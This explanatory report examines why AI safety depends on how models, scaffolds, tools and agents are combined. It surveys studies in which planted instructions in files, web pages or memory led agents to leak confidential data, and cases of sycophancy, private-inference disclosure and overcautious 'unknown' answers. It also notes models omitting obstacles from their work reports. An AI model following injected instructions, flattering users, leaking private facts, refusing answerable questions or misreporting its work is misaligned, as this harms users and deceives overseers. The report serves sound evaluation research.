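In a follow-up experiment, Gringras ran three versions of a four-call scaffold that differed only in how strongly the prompts told the model to check for bias. The mildest version changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. The strongest lowered it in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. On questions with a clear answer in the passage, "unknown" responses rose from 9.4% with a direct call to 31.6% with the scaffold. By contrast, strong instructions to check for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six models, by 18.7 points for Llama 4.

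The models did answer differently, but a BBQ accuracy score doesn't distinguish errors of excessive caution from errors of prejudice. A developer who saw only the lower score might try to fix a bias problem when the model was refusing to commit to answers. Similarly, a critic with strict instructions to look for fraud could make the bill-paying agent reject legitimate invoices.

### Two models that moved in opposite directions

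Map-reduce barely changed the average sycophancy score across models, but it had large and opposite effects on two of them. The table shows the share of answers that were not sycophantic.

| | Direct call | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| Average of the two | 30.0% | 31.0% | +1.0 |

Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one part depends on which other part it is combined with. Its size here is the difference between the two changes:

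18.8 − (−16.8) = 35.6 points

A scaffold's average effect can be close to zero even when the scaffold changes each model's score substantially. Adding the average effect of 1 point to Opus 4.6's direct score gives a prediction of 50.0%, which is nearly 18 points too high. The difference between the models accounts for 56% of the variation among the four scores in the table, the interaction between model and setup accounts for 44%, and the difference between the two setups' averages accounts for only 0.1%.

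The scaffold also changed how the models ranked. Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic of the five models with a direct call, but only the third least sycophantic with map-reduce, behind GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2.

One possible cause is how often each model copied personal details into its sub-questions. If a sub-question leaves out the person's politics and opinions, the worker has no information about which answer would please them. Opus 4.6 repeated such details for 50.4% of the questions and Llama 4 for only 25.8%. When Llama 4 left them out, 35.8% of its final answers were not sycophantic, compared with 12.4% when it included them. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 46.0% and 18.7%. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. Gringras looked for the pattern only after seeing the results, and the questions whose details get copied may be the ones most likely to produce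 sycophantic answers anyway.

### How much the scaffold matters on average

Across all 60,112 answers, the type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in whether an answer was safe, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. This is good evidence that scaffolds do not generally transform a model's safety, as are the results from a version of map-reduce in which all three workers saw the full question. That version gave 772 correct or safe answers out of 1,100 on the multiple-choice questions, exactly as many as the direct call, and 837 on the open-ended ones, compared with 843 for the direct call.

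But a factor can explain little of the variation and still matter. The choice of model explained only 1.5%, and few people would call that choice unimportant. Most of the variation, 77.6%, was between individual answers from the same model, in the same setup, on the same benchmark, so even a 7-point loss in one of four setups explains very little of the total. Much of the benchmark's share reflects how hard each test is to pass, since direct-call scores ranged from 33.8% on sycophancy to 90.8% on BBQ.

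The interaction between model and scaffold also explained just 0.5%, so the split between Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 is an extreme case. Some combinations still showed large effects. For example, DeepSeek V3.2's TruthfulQA score differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst scaffolds.

The results suggest that scaffolds usually have little effect when they keep the whole question and add no forceful instructions. One reason for caution is that Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested. Without that model's results, the map-reduce loss falls to 5.6 points but remains clear.

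### Whether the safest model stays the safest

Question-and-answer benchmarks leave out most of what an agent does. *AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work with files, websites and tools. It combined four scaffolds (Hermes, OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex) with five models, for 20 pairs.

The researchers made 328 cases from 76 ordinary tasks, such as writing a manual from a folder of documents. In each case, they planted a harmful instruction in one place, such as an uploaded file, a web page or the agent's stored memory. The instruction might tell the agent to copy confidential details into the manual. A run counted as unsafe if it triggered any of the warning signs chosen beforehand for that case. For some cases, an attempt was enough, even if something blocked it.

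Each pair ran every case once. Of the 6,560 runs, 68.0% were unsafe, and the agent still completed its assigned task in 97% of those. The table shows the share of unsafe runs for each pair.

| Model | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 51.2% | 46.3% | 46.3% | 51.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 59.8% | 58.2% | 61.6% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6% | 65.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
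| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 83.2% | 79.3% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.6% | 77.4% | 76.5% | 89.9% |

Qwen3.7-Plus was the safest model in every scaffold, followed by MiniMax-M3 and then GPT-5.5. Only two runs separated MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5 in Codex. The order changed only at the bottom, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the least safe model in Hermes and Codex, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least safe in the other two scaffolds.

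In Zhou and colleagues' results, the choice of model affected the unsafe rate far more than the choice of scaffold. The models' unsafe rates, averaged over the scaffolds, ranged from 48.8% to 83.4%, while the scaffolds' rates, averaged over the models, ranged only from 66.0% to 70.9%. These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that safety depends on how the scaffold and model work together rather than on either alone.

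Simple addition also describes these results quite well. Take a model's average unsafe rate, then add the difference between the scaffold's average and the overall average of 68.0%. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Hermes, this gives

83.4 + (68.9 − 68.0) = 84.3%

The actual rate was 89.6%, and the prediction error was the largest among the 20 pairs. The calculation uses averages from already tested pairs, so it doesn't show how accurate a prediction for an untested pair would be. But it suggests that the interactions here were much smaller than the one between Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 on sycophancy.

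Differences between scaffolds could matter to a company choosing a product. Moving DeepSeek-V4-Pro from Claude Code to Codex added 44 unsafe runs out of 328, but the same move made no difference for GPT-5.5. A test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in one of these scaffolds would be a poor substitute for a test in the other.

An agent can also look safer because it never came across the planted instruction. Qwen3.7-Plus had a lower unsafe rate in Claude Code (46.3%) than in Hermes (51.2%). But in Claude Code, 22 of its runs left too little evidence for a verdict, and another 56 were safe without any record that the agent had seen the instruction or defended against it. In Hermes, the numbers were 1 and 38. When Zhou and colleagues excluded runs like these, the unsafe rate was higher in Claude Code (60.8%) than in Hermes (58.1%). Qwen3.7-Plus was still the safest model in every scaffold by this measure.

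Where the instruction appeared often mattered as well. The researchers compared cases with the same task, method of persuasion and intended harm, but with the instruction in different parts of the agent's surroundings. The verdict changed with the location in 260 of 640 comparisons, though some of these changes may be chance because each agent ran each case only once. Still, a scaffold that loads stored memories or add-on instructions into the prompt could expose the model to attacks that a test using only uploaded files would miss.

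### Scaffold effects on capability scores

A scaffold can change a model's measured capability much more than it changed average safety in these studies. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

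The main difference is how much of its earlier work the model can access. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official scaffold discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. The model could access its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

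OpenAI changed the scaffold to keep the model's reasoning and summarise long histories. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score and makes the software that provides these features, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a similar gap with GPT-6 Astra. The table shows the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* for each level of reasoning the tester requested.

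| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The effect of reasoning effort depended heavily on the scaffold. Raising effort from low to maximum added 45 points on the standard setup, where the model could keep only the notes it chose to write. On the adapted setup, the same change added less than 1 point, partly because the score was already close to 100%. A developer who tested only the adapted setup might conclude that low effort was good enough, then get much worse results in a product that discarded the reasoning.

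The choice of setup can also change which model ranks first. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, about 9 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's results table, Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%, about 2 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

ARC Prize now publishes results from both setups because they measure different things. The standard setup compares models through the same minimal interface, while the adapted one measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. The adapted score is more useful to a company whose product uses those features, but both scores may be poor predictors for a company that has built its own scaffold.

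Instructions in a scaffold can also make up for a weakness in a model. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that the two new models did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two tests of honest reporting, more often failing to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. Those instructions are part of Codex, so a company that runs GPT-6.2 Astra in another scaffold would need to write its own and test whether they work.

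## Harm that arises only when permitted parts are combined

An agent can do something that none of its parts could do alone, even when every part behaves exactly as it did in its test. Suppose the company with the bill-paying agent adds a tool that reads staff records, so that the agent can answer questions about expenses. The agent already has a tool that sends email. Neither tool can disclose a salary to an outsider on its own, because the records tool sends nothing out of the company and the email tool has no access to salary data. But an agent with both tools can look up a salary and paste it into a reply to Harlow Print.

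Neither tool has a fault that its developer could fix. Each has a disclosure rate of zero when tested alone, so no calculation from those two rates could predict the disclosure that occurs when the tools are combined.

### A proof with three capabilities

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turned this pattern into a theorem about capabilities, meaning the things a system is able to do. Spera's model uses rules that list what a system needs and what it can then do. For the company's agent, the rule is

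{read records, send email} → {disclose a record}

A rule applies only when the system has every capability on the rule's left-hand side. A system's closure is the set of all capabilities it can reach, found by starting with those it has and adding the result of every rule that applies until nothing new appears. The system is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capabilities. Here, the only forbidden capability is disclosing a record.

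| Starting capabilities | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Read records | Read records | Yes |
| Send email | Send email | Yes |
| Read records, send email | Read records, send email, disclose a record | No |

This example proves that two safe sets of capabilities can form an unsafe one. Any such example needs at least three capabilities, because it must include two different capabilities to combine and a forbidden one that neither provides alone.

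Simpler models use one-to-one links, where an arrow from one capability to another means that the first is enough to provide the second. These models can't represent the disclosure rule. An arrow from "read records" to "disclose a record" would wrongly imply that the records tool can disclose salaries by itself, but with no arrow to "disclose a record", the combination would look safe. With one-to-one links, anything a combined system can reach lies on a path from a single starting capability. One of the parts could therefore already reach it alone, so combining two safe parts would always produce a safe system.

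In Spera's statement that the failure is "invisible to pairwise graph models", "pairwise" describes the one-to-one links in those models, not testing tools in pairs. A developer who tested the two tools together could find the problem immediately. Testing in pairs misses the harm only when it depends on three or more parts. If the staff records were encrypted and a third tool decrypted them, every pair of tools would pass. An agent with 20 tools has 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million possible subsets.

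Instead of checking each of these, a developer can run one closure calculation on the full set of 20 tools. In Spera's model, an extra capability can only add to what a system can do, so if the full set is safe, every smaller set is safe too. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) contains a similar theorem about skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code for agents. Every skill in a safe combination is itself safe, but individually safe skills can form an unsafe combination.

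Some parts of real agents are protective, which complicates this. A transfer tool may be safe in an agent with a filter and unsafe without one, so a good result for the whole agent doesn't show that the tool is safe elsewhere. The calculation also depends on people writing the right rules. If nobody notices that reading and sending together allow disclosure, the closure will look safe.

### Lists of approved agents

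Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, proved a related result about agents that exchange messages. A four-agent example shows how it works. Sender 1 sends the number 1 and stops, while Sender 2 sends the number 2 and stops. Receiver 1 does something dangerous if it receives a 1, and otherwise stops. Receiver 2 does the same if it receives a 2. Each agent is safe alone, but a sender and receiver with the same number are dangerous together.

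| | Receiver 1 | Receiver 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender 1 | Dangerous | Safe |
| Sender 2 | Safe | Dangerous |

Suppose a company wants a list of approved agents such that a pair is safe exactly when both members are on the list. Sender 1 and Receiver 2 are safe together, as are Sender 2 and Receiver 1, so all four agents must be on the list. But then the company would also be approving the two dangerous pairs, so no list can meet its requirement.

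The proof rules out a perfectly accurate list, but a cautious list is still possible. A list containing only Sender 1 and Receiver 2 would never approve a dangerous pair, though it would also exclude a safe pair, Sender 2 and Receiver 1. But a tester who examined the agents one at a time would have no reason to leave any of them off the list.

A monitor that could read every agent's messages and history could spot a dangerous match before the receiver acted. Franco and Gershenson agree that this would reduce the problem to checking a single, larger agent. But checking one agent is already hard. They prove that no procedure can always predict whether an agent with unlimited time and memory will run a dangerous program. If the agents have fixed limits, a monitor could in principle check every state they might be in, but the number of states grows very quickly. If each of three agents has 1,000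 possible states, together they have a billion.

The agents' owners may also refuse to allow such a monitor. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes systems that one organisation governs completely, platforms that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. One organisation can give a monitor access to everything only in the first kind. If Harlow Print had its own invoicing agent, the agent's history might include what other customers pay, so Harlow Print would have good reason to keep it private.

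### What the proofs leave open

These theorems show that approving each component can't guarantee a safe system. A single counterexample is enough to disprove such a guarantee, so the theorems don't establish that dangerous combinations are common. Spera calls the three-capability example "intentionally minimal" and acknowledges that security researchers have studied this kind of combination for decades.

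Spera also analysed 900 multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several capabilities at once. Such steps are therefore common, but they are often harmless. In Spera's example, a travel agent needs both a price and a visa check before it can book a flight. To learn how often combinations are dangerous, researchers have to look at what the combined capabilities allow.

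### Risky pairs in a public registry

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. They used a program to scan each skill's text and code for eight capabilities, then checked for ten forbidden combinations of them, such as reading files and sending data over a network.

More than half of the skills (869) had a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 passed, and they form 211,575 possible pairs. In 22.25% of these pairs, the two skills together had a forbidden combination that neither had alone. The combination of reading files and sending data appeared in 72% of the flagged pairs.

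Most of these warnings were false alarms, partly because the scanner could count a capability as present when a skill's documentation only mentioned it. A person reviewed 200 of the warnings, 20 for each forbidden combination. After weighting by how common each combination was, Wang and colleagues estimated that 18.2% of warnings were real, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3% to 27.4%. For the combination of reading files and sending data, only 2 of the 20 warnings were real.

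That implies that about 4% of all the pairs are risky, assuming that the warnings for any one pair are either all correct or all wrong. The estimate depends on one reviewer, who saw the verdicts of two language models before deciding. Even a 4% rate matters when an agent has many skills. Ten skills form 45 pairs, so a random selection of ten from the 651 would contain about 1.8 risky pairs on average. People don't choose skills at random, so the figure for actual users could be higher or lower.

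An agent with a risky pair of skills has the means to do harm but may never do it. Wang and colleagues gave six models the same harmful request and varied which skills appeared in the prompt. The models complied in 17 of 18 runs with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 11 of 18 with a pair that provided the capabilities the request needed. The matching pair didn't make the models more likely to comply in these runs. However, the models could only write a reply, so the test couldn't measure how much harm the pair made possible.

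### Private facts pieced together from several sources

An agent can also disclose private information when nobody has asked for anything harmful. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant preparing an employee's expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, the calendar shows a matching lunch, the contact list identifies the guest as a recruiter at a competitor, and the search history contains "non-compete validity". The assistant concludes that the employee may be looking for a new job and mentions it in the report, which goes to the employee's manager.

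The researchers wrote 1,000 cases like this. Each task required results from two to five tools, which together supported a private conclusion that the agent could finish the task without mentioning. No single result supported that conclusion, so a filter that examined each result separately would not have found it. Six models chose their tools, received prepared results and wrote an answer. On average, they completed 98.0% of the tasks and disclosed the private conclusion in 88.6%.

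Disclosure was more common when the conclusion depended on more sources, rising from 78.7% with two to 93.4% with five. The task didn't require disclosure. In one case, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B chose the same tools, saw the same results and completed the task, but only Qwen3-32B disclosed the private fact.

Privacy instructions reduced disclosure only somewhat. With reasoning turned on, four of the models disclosed the private conclusion in 81.4% of cases without such instructions and in 69.8% with the most effective ones. Qiao and colleagues built every case to contain a private inference, so these figures measure how often the models disclosed one when it was available, not how often disclosure happens in everyday use.

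In other systems, the information is spread across several agents. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, created 119 scenarios in which each agent had one table of data. For example, one agent could match customer numbers to names, and another could match the same numbers to purchases. A questioner who combined their answers could learn something private about a named person. The researchers also included harmless questions that required combining answers in the same way, because agents that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

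The table compares three ways for the agents to decide whether to answer. In the first, each agent reasons only from its own data. In the other two, the agents also know which combinations are sensitive and remember earlier questions, and any single vote can block an answer. In one of these, the agent votes several times by itself, and in the other, all the agents share their histories and vote together. The first figure in each cell is the share of private facts protected, and the second is the share of harmless questions answered successfully.

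| Method | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own data only | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Repeated votes by one agent | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| Votes by all agents with shared histories | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro protected more private facts when one agent voted repeatedly, but they also blocked more harmless questions. Sharing histories gave a better balance between protecting facts and answering questions for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about the same balance for Qwen3-32B. GPT-5 did about as well without voting or sharing. When each agent had only the list of sensitive combinations and its own history, GPT-5 protected 92.1% of private facts and answered 64.0% of harmless questions.

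A wider view therefore helped in some cases, but less than a developer might expect from the theorems. Patil and colleagues gave the questioner a correct plan for combining the answers, so their results are closer to a worst case than to typical use.

### A privacy guarantee that adds up

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that publishers of statistics have long faced a similar problem. Several database answers can together reveal a protected fact even if each looks safe alone. Suppose a company publishes a team's total monthly pay as $61,000 in March and $55,500 in April, after one person has left. Neither total alone reveals anyone's salary, but if nobody else's pay changed, the difference shows that the person who left earned $5,500 a month.

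Differential privacy is a standard for releasing statistics in which the losses from separate releases do add up to a known limit. It works by adding random noise and limiting how much one person's data can affect the probability of any result. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in only one person's record. A method M has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for every possible result,

P(M(D) gives the result) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) gives the result)

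For example, a survey program might report a person's yes-or-no answer correctly three-quarters of the time and reverse it otherwise. A reported "yes" is then three times as likely when the true answer is yes as when it is no, so the loss is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the program reports the same answer again with fresh noise, two reports of "yes" are nine times as likely when the true answer is yes as when it is no, and the loss is ln 9, or about 2.2.

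The general proof starts from the same rule as the proof for fair hiring stages, which is that the chance of two results is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. One person's data can multiply the first chance by at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so it can multiply their product by at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂). The limit on the total loss is therefore the sum of the separate limits.

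A known limit can still be too high. Someone who began with no idea of the true answer would be 75% sure after one reported "yes", 90% sure after two, and more than 99.99% sure after ten. But the publisher can calculate these probabilities in advance and decide when to stop.

Tool approvals don't combine the way differential privacy guarantees do, because they record only whether a tool can cause a disclosure by itself. The records tool and the email tool both pass, but those results don't show what each contributes to a disclosure when the two are used together. Differential privacy counts every partial clue, even one that is useless alone, and its limit holds whatever else the person reading the output already knows.

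The proof also requires each release to meet its limit given all the earlier ones, just as parity at each hiring stage has to hold among the people who reached it. Otherwise, two releases that reveal nothing separately can reveal everything together. Suppose a program encodes a secret yes or no by flipping a fair coin and reversing the answer if the coin lands heads. Someone who sees only the encoded answer or only the coin flip can do no better than guess at random, but someone who sees both can work out the secret.

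Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, looked for a similar limit for agents that work in a chain, each with its own secret. They measured leakage in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. They concluded that if each of N agents leaks at most ε bits about its own secret, the final output leaks at most (2^N − 1)ε bits. For five agents that each leak at most 0.1 bits, the limit is 3.1 bits.

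This limit seems higher than it needs to be. If the secrets are independent and the agents share only what they pass down the chain, a standard rule for adding up information gives a limit of only 0.5 bits. But if the agents share other information, even 3.1 bits may be too low. For example, the first agent could encode its secret with a coin flip that the second agent also knows. By this measure, neither agent would leak anything about its own secret, but the second agent could decode the first one's secret and put it in the final output.

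Differential privacy is useful for statistics about many people, where a little noise does no harm. It can't protect the bill-paying agent's transfers, because a payment needs the exact amount and account number. Where it does apply, separate owners can combine their guarantees by sharing only their privacy-loss limits, without opening their systems to each other. If two companies release statistics about the same people, using independent noise and a limit of 1 each, the combined limit is 2.

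## What is tested before release, and deployed failures those tests missed

Before a release, AI companies test the base model alone and with some of the product's other parts attached, and they often try the finished product with staff or a small group of users. Failures still get through, sometimes because the testers ran a different configuration from the one people use, or because they ran the right one but measured the wrong thing.

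### Which configuration each result belongs to

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that ChatGPT updates went through at the time. Staff ran fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths and coding, along with safety tests that could block a launch. Experts also talked to the model in what they called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test to see how they reacted.

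Scores for newer models also come from several configurations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a score on harmful requests of 94.67% for the model alone and 99.53% for the model with claude.ai's standing instructions. OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate for Astra measures how the model responds to jailbreaks. OpenAI tests how Astra behaves towards a filter in separate runs that begin after a denial. A company that builds its own agent on either model can't infer its own risk from any of these figures.

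Tests of hacking ability usually leave out safeguards on purpose, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes as standard practice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, also leaves them out, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

| What testers run | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model with safeguards off | AISI's hacking tests | What could the model do if no filter stopped it? |
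| Model with some of a product's parts | Fable 5.1 with claude.ai's standing instructions | How does the model respond in this setting? |
| Product as shipped | OpenAI's A/B tests | How do users react to what they get? |

### What a test with the safeguards off can show

AISI turns the filters off to find the limit of what a model can do. This limit matters because attackers may get around the filters, and some people inside AI companies and partner organisations use models without them.

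Suppose a model with no filters completes 30 of 100 attacks. Adding a filter to the same 100 runs could leave anywhere from 0 to 30 successful attacks, depending on how many of those 30 it catches. Testing the model without the filter therefore gives only an upper limit for the filtered system.

If the model completes none of the 100 attacks with the safeguards off, adding a filter that only blocks actions won't help it complete one. But a better scaffold or more tools might, so the result is useful only if the testers gave the model at least as much help as the product will. OpenAI nearly tripled a model's score on puzzle games just by letting it keep its earlier reasoning, and a similar change could turn a failed attack into a successful one.

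### What official guidance asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, asks developers to test these models with scaffolds and tools like those they expect people to use, and to check whether the safeguards work and whether people can get around them. The developer still has to guess how other companies will use the model, and the code doesn't require it to test each of their products.

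In the United States, the main general guidance is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the standards agency NIST published in 2023. It recommends that organisations measure a system's performance in conditions similar to those in which they will use it, and that they manage risks from other companies' software and data.

AISI is not a regulator, so its advice creates no legal duties. After an incident in July 2026, it advised other evaluators to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default, to monitor runs as they happen, and to limit in advance what a model could do beyond its task. This advice is more about running tests safely than about which configuration to test. AISI sometimes builds realistic settings for its own tests. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes testing with a scaffold that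 resembles how an AI company might use a model internally.

### When each part has a different supplier

The bill-paying agent might use one company's model, another's scaffold and a third's filter. Each supplier can show good results for its own part, but none has run the parts together. The small company with the complete agent may not know how to test it.

*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews research and laws on hiring systems assembled from several suppliers' parts. In its example, one company supplies the program that reads CVs, another supplies the ranking program, and the employer sets the cut-off score. Each part may look unbiased alone, but the assembled system can still discriminate. If the suppliers use different definitions of fairness, the system may not meet any of them.

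The laws in the review divide the duties differently:

- **The EU's AI Act** treats recruitment software as high-risk. The company that provides it must manage risks and have the system assessed, while the employer that uses it must ensure human oversight and monitor the results.
- **Colorado's AI law**, as Sharma and Molamohammadi describe it, puts parallel duties on developers and employers, but doesn't specify what information an impact assessment needs.
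- **New York City's Local Law 144** puts every duty on the employer, including a yearly bias audit. Suppliers can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets.

The New York law can impose a duty on someone who has no means of carrying it out. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research that found only 5% of employers had posted the required audit reports. The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because some employers fall outside its scope. A separate analysis of 116 audits found missing demographic data and unclear methods.

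The law also requires an audit of "the automated tool" without making clear whether that means each program or the whole process. An employer could audit only the ranking program and miss everyone the CV reader had already removed. Sharma and Molamohammadi find the same uncertainty about which stage the four-fifths rule applies to. For Title VII claims, *Connecticut v. Teal* settled part of this question by allowing a rejected applicant to challenge a single stage.

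Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single party could see enough to audit the assembled system, even if everyone cooperated. That seems too strong if the aim is only to detect discrimination. An employer could run test applications through the whole process and compare results across groups without knowing how any of the programs work. Finding the cause is much harder, and fixing it may be harder still because the employer, though legally responsible, can't change the supplier's program.

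Among other measures, the review recommends testing the parts separately and together, recording which version of each part made each decision, and agreeing in the contract who fixes what. Because it is a review, it contains no evidence on how well these measures work. The records would clearly help, however, because suppliers update their programs all the time, and without a record of the versions, nobody can rebuild the configuration that made a disputed decision.

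### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt that Sunday night to reduce the problem and began rolling back the update on Monday.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, newer data and feedback from users. Each had looked beneficial on its own. During training, OpenAI scores a model's responses using several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

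As a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal takes 3 points off a flattering response, and each of three changes adds 1.2 points to it. With any one change, flattery still loses 1.8 points and training discourages it, but with all three it gains 0.6 points and training encourages it. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would see a model that still avoided flattery each time.

OpenAI tested the separate changes and also ran its full set of checks on the combined model, with generally good results. Some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test seemed to like it.

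None of the pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. The A/B test relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added as a reward signal in training. People often enjoy flattery, so a model that learned to flatter them would tend to do well in both training and the A/B test.

An end-to-end test that scored sycophancy would plausibly have caught the problem, and OpenAI has since added such tests to its release process. The test would also have needed to include the product's standing instructions, or system message. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as writing that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

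### Faults in the software that runs Claude

In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. The models had not changed, but Anthropic eventually found three bugs in the software that sends requests to its servers and runs the models on them.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's findings. The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. The second, a wrong setting, corrupted the output of several models. The third, a fault in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a chip, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

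Two of these bugs became serious because of another change. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the first initially affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Engineers then changed how they distributed work across the servers, and the figure reached 16% in the worst hour. The compiler fault had existed for longer, but a workaround for a different problem had hidden it. In both cases, one part was already faulty, and a change elsewhere determined how much harm the fault did.

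Anthropic's evaluations failed to detect a drop in Claude's quality. One reason, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, is that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A test that scores only whether the model finished its task can therefore miss a fault in one part. This weakness of end-to-end tests is the reverse of the usual problem with component evaluations, which can miss failures of the whole pipeline.

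A test on the live servers might also have missed the routing bug in its early stage. If a bug affects 0.8% of requests at random, the chance that a test of 100 requests contains none of them is

0.992¹⁰⁰ = 0.45

Even if a test included one or two affected requests, evaluators would have to tell them apart from the model's ordinary mistakes. With 16% of requests affected, the same test would include about 16 of them.

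### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had quality problems in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes to the product. People who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API didn't have these problems, so an evaluation of the models alone would have missed them.

The first change lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Users disliked the trade-off, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. The tests were informative here, but Anthropic misjudged what its customers would prefer.

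The second change introduced a bug in the scaffold. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the scaffold was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, to save time and money, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude continued without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

This bug got past code reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of a program), end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most of the staff's command-line sessions. To catch it, an end-to-end test would have had to leave a session idle for over an hour, continue it for several turns, and use the public build.

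The third change is the clearest example of an interaction. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of testing found no loss of quality. After the release on April 16, the line combined with other changes to the instructions to make Claude's coding worse.

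Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. A wider end-to-end test could therefore have caught this problem before release. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes these instructions. It also wants more staff to use the exact public version of Claude Code.

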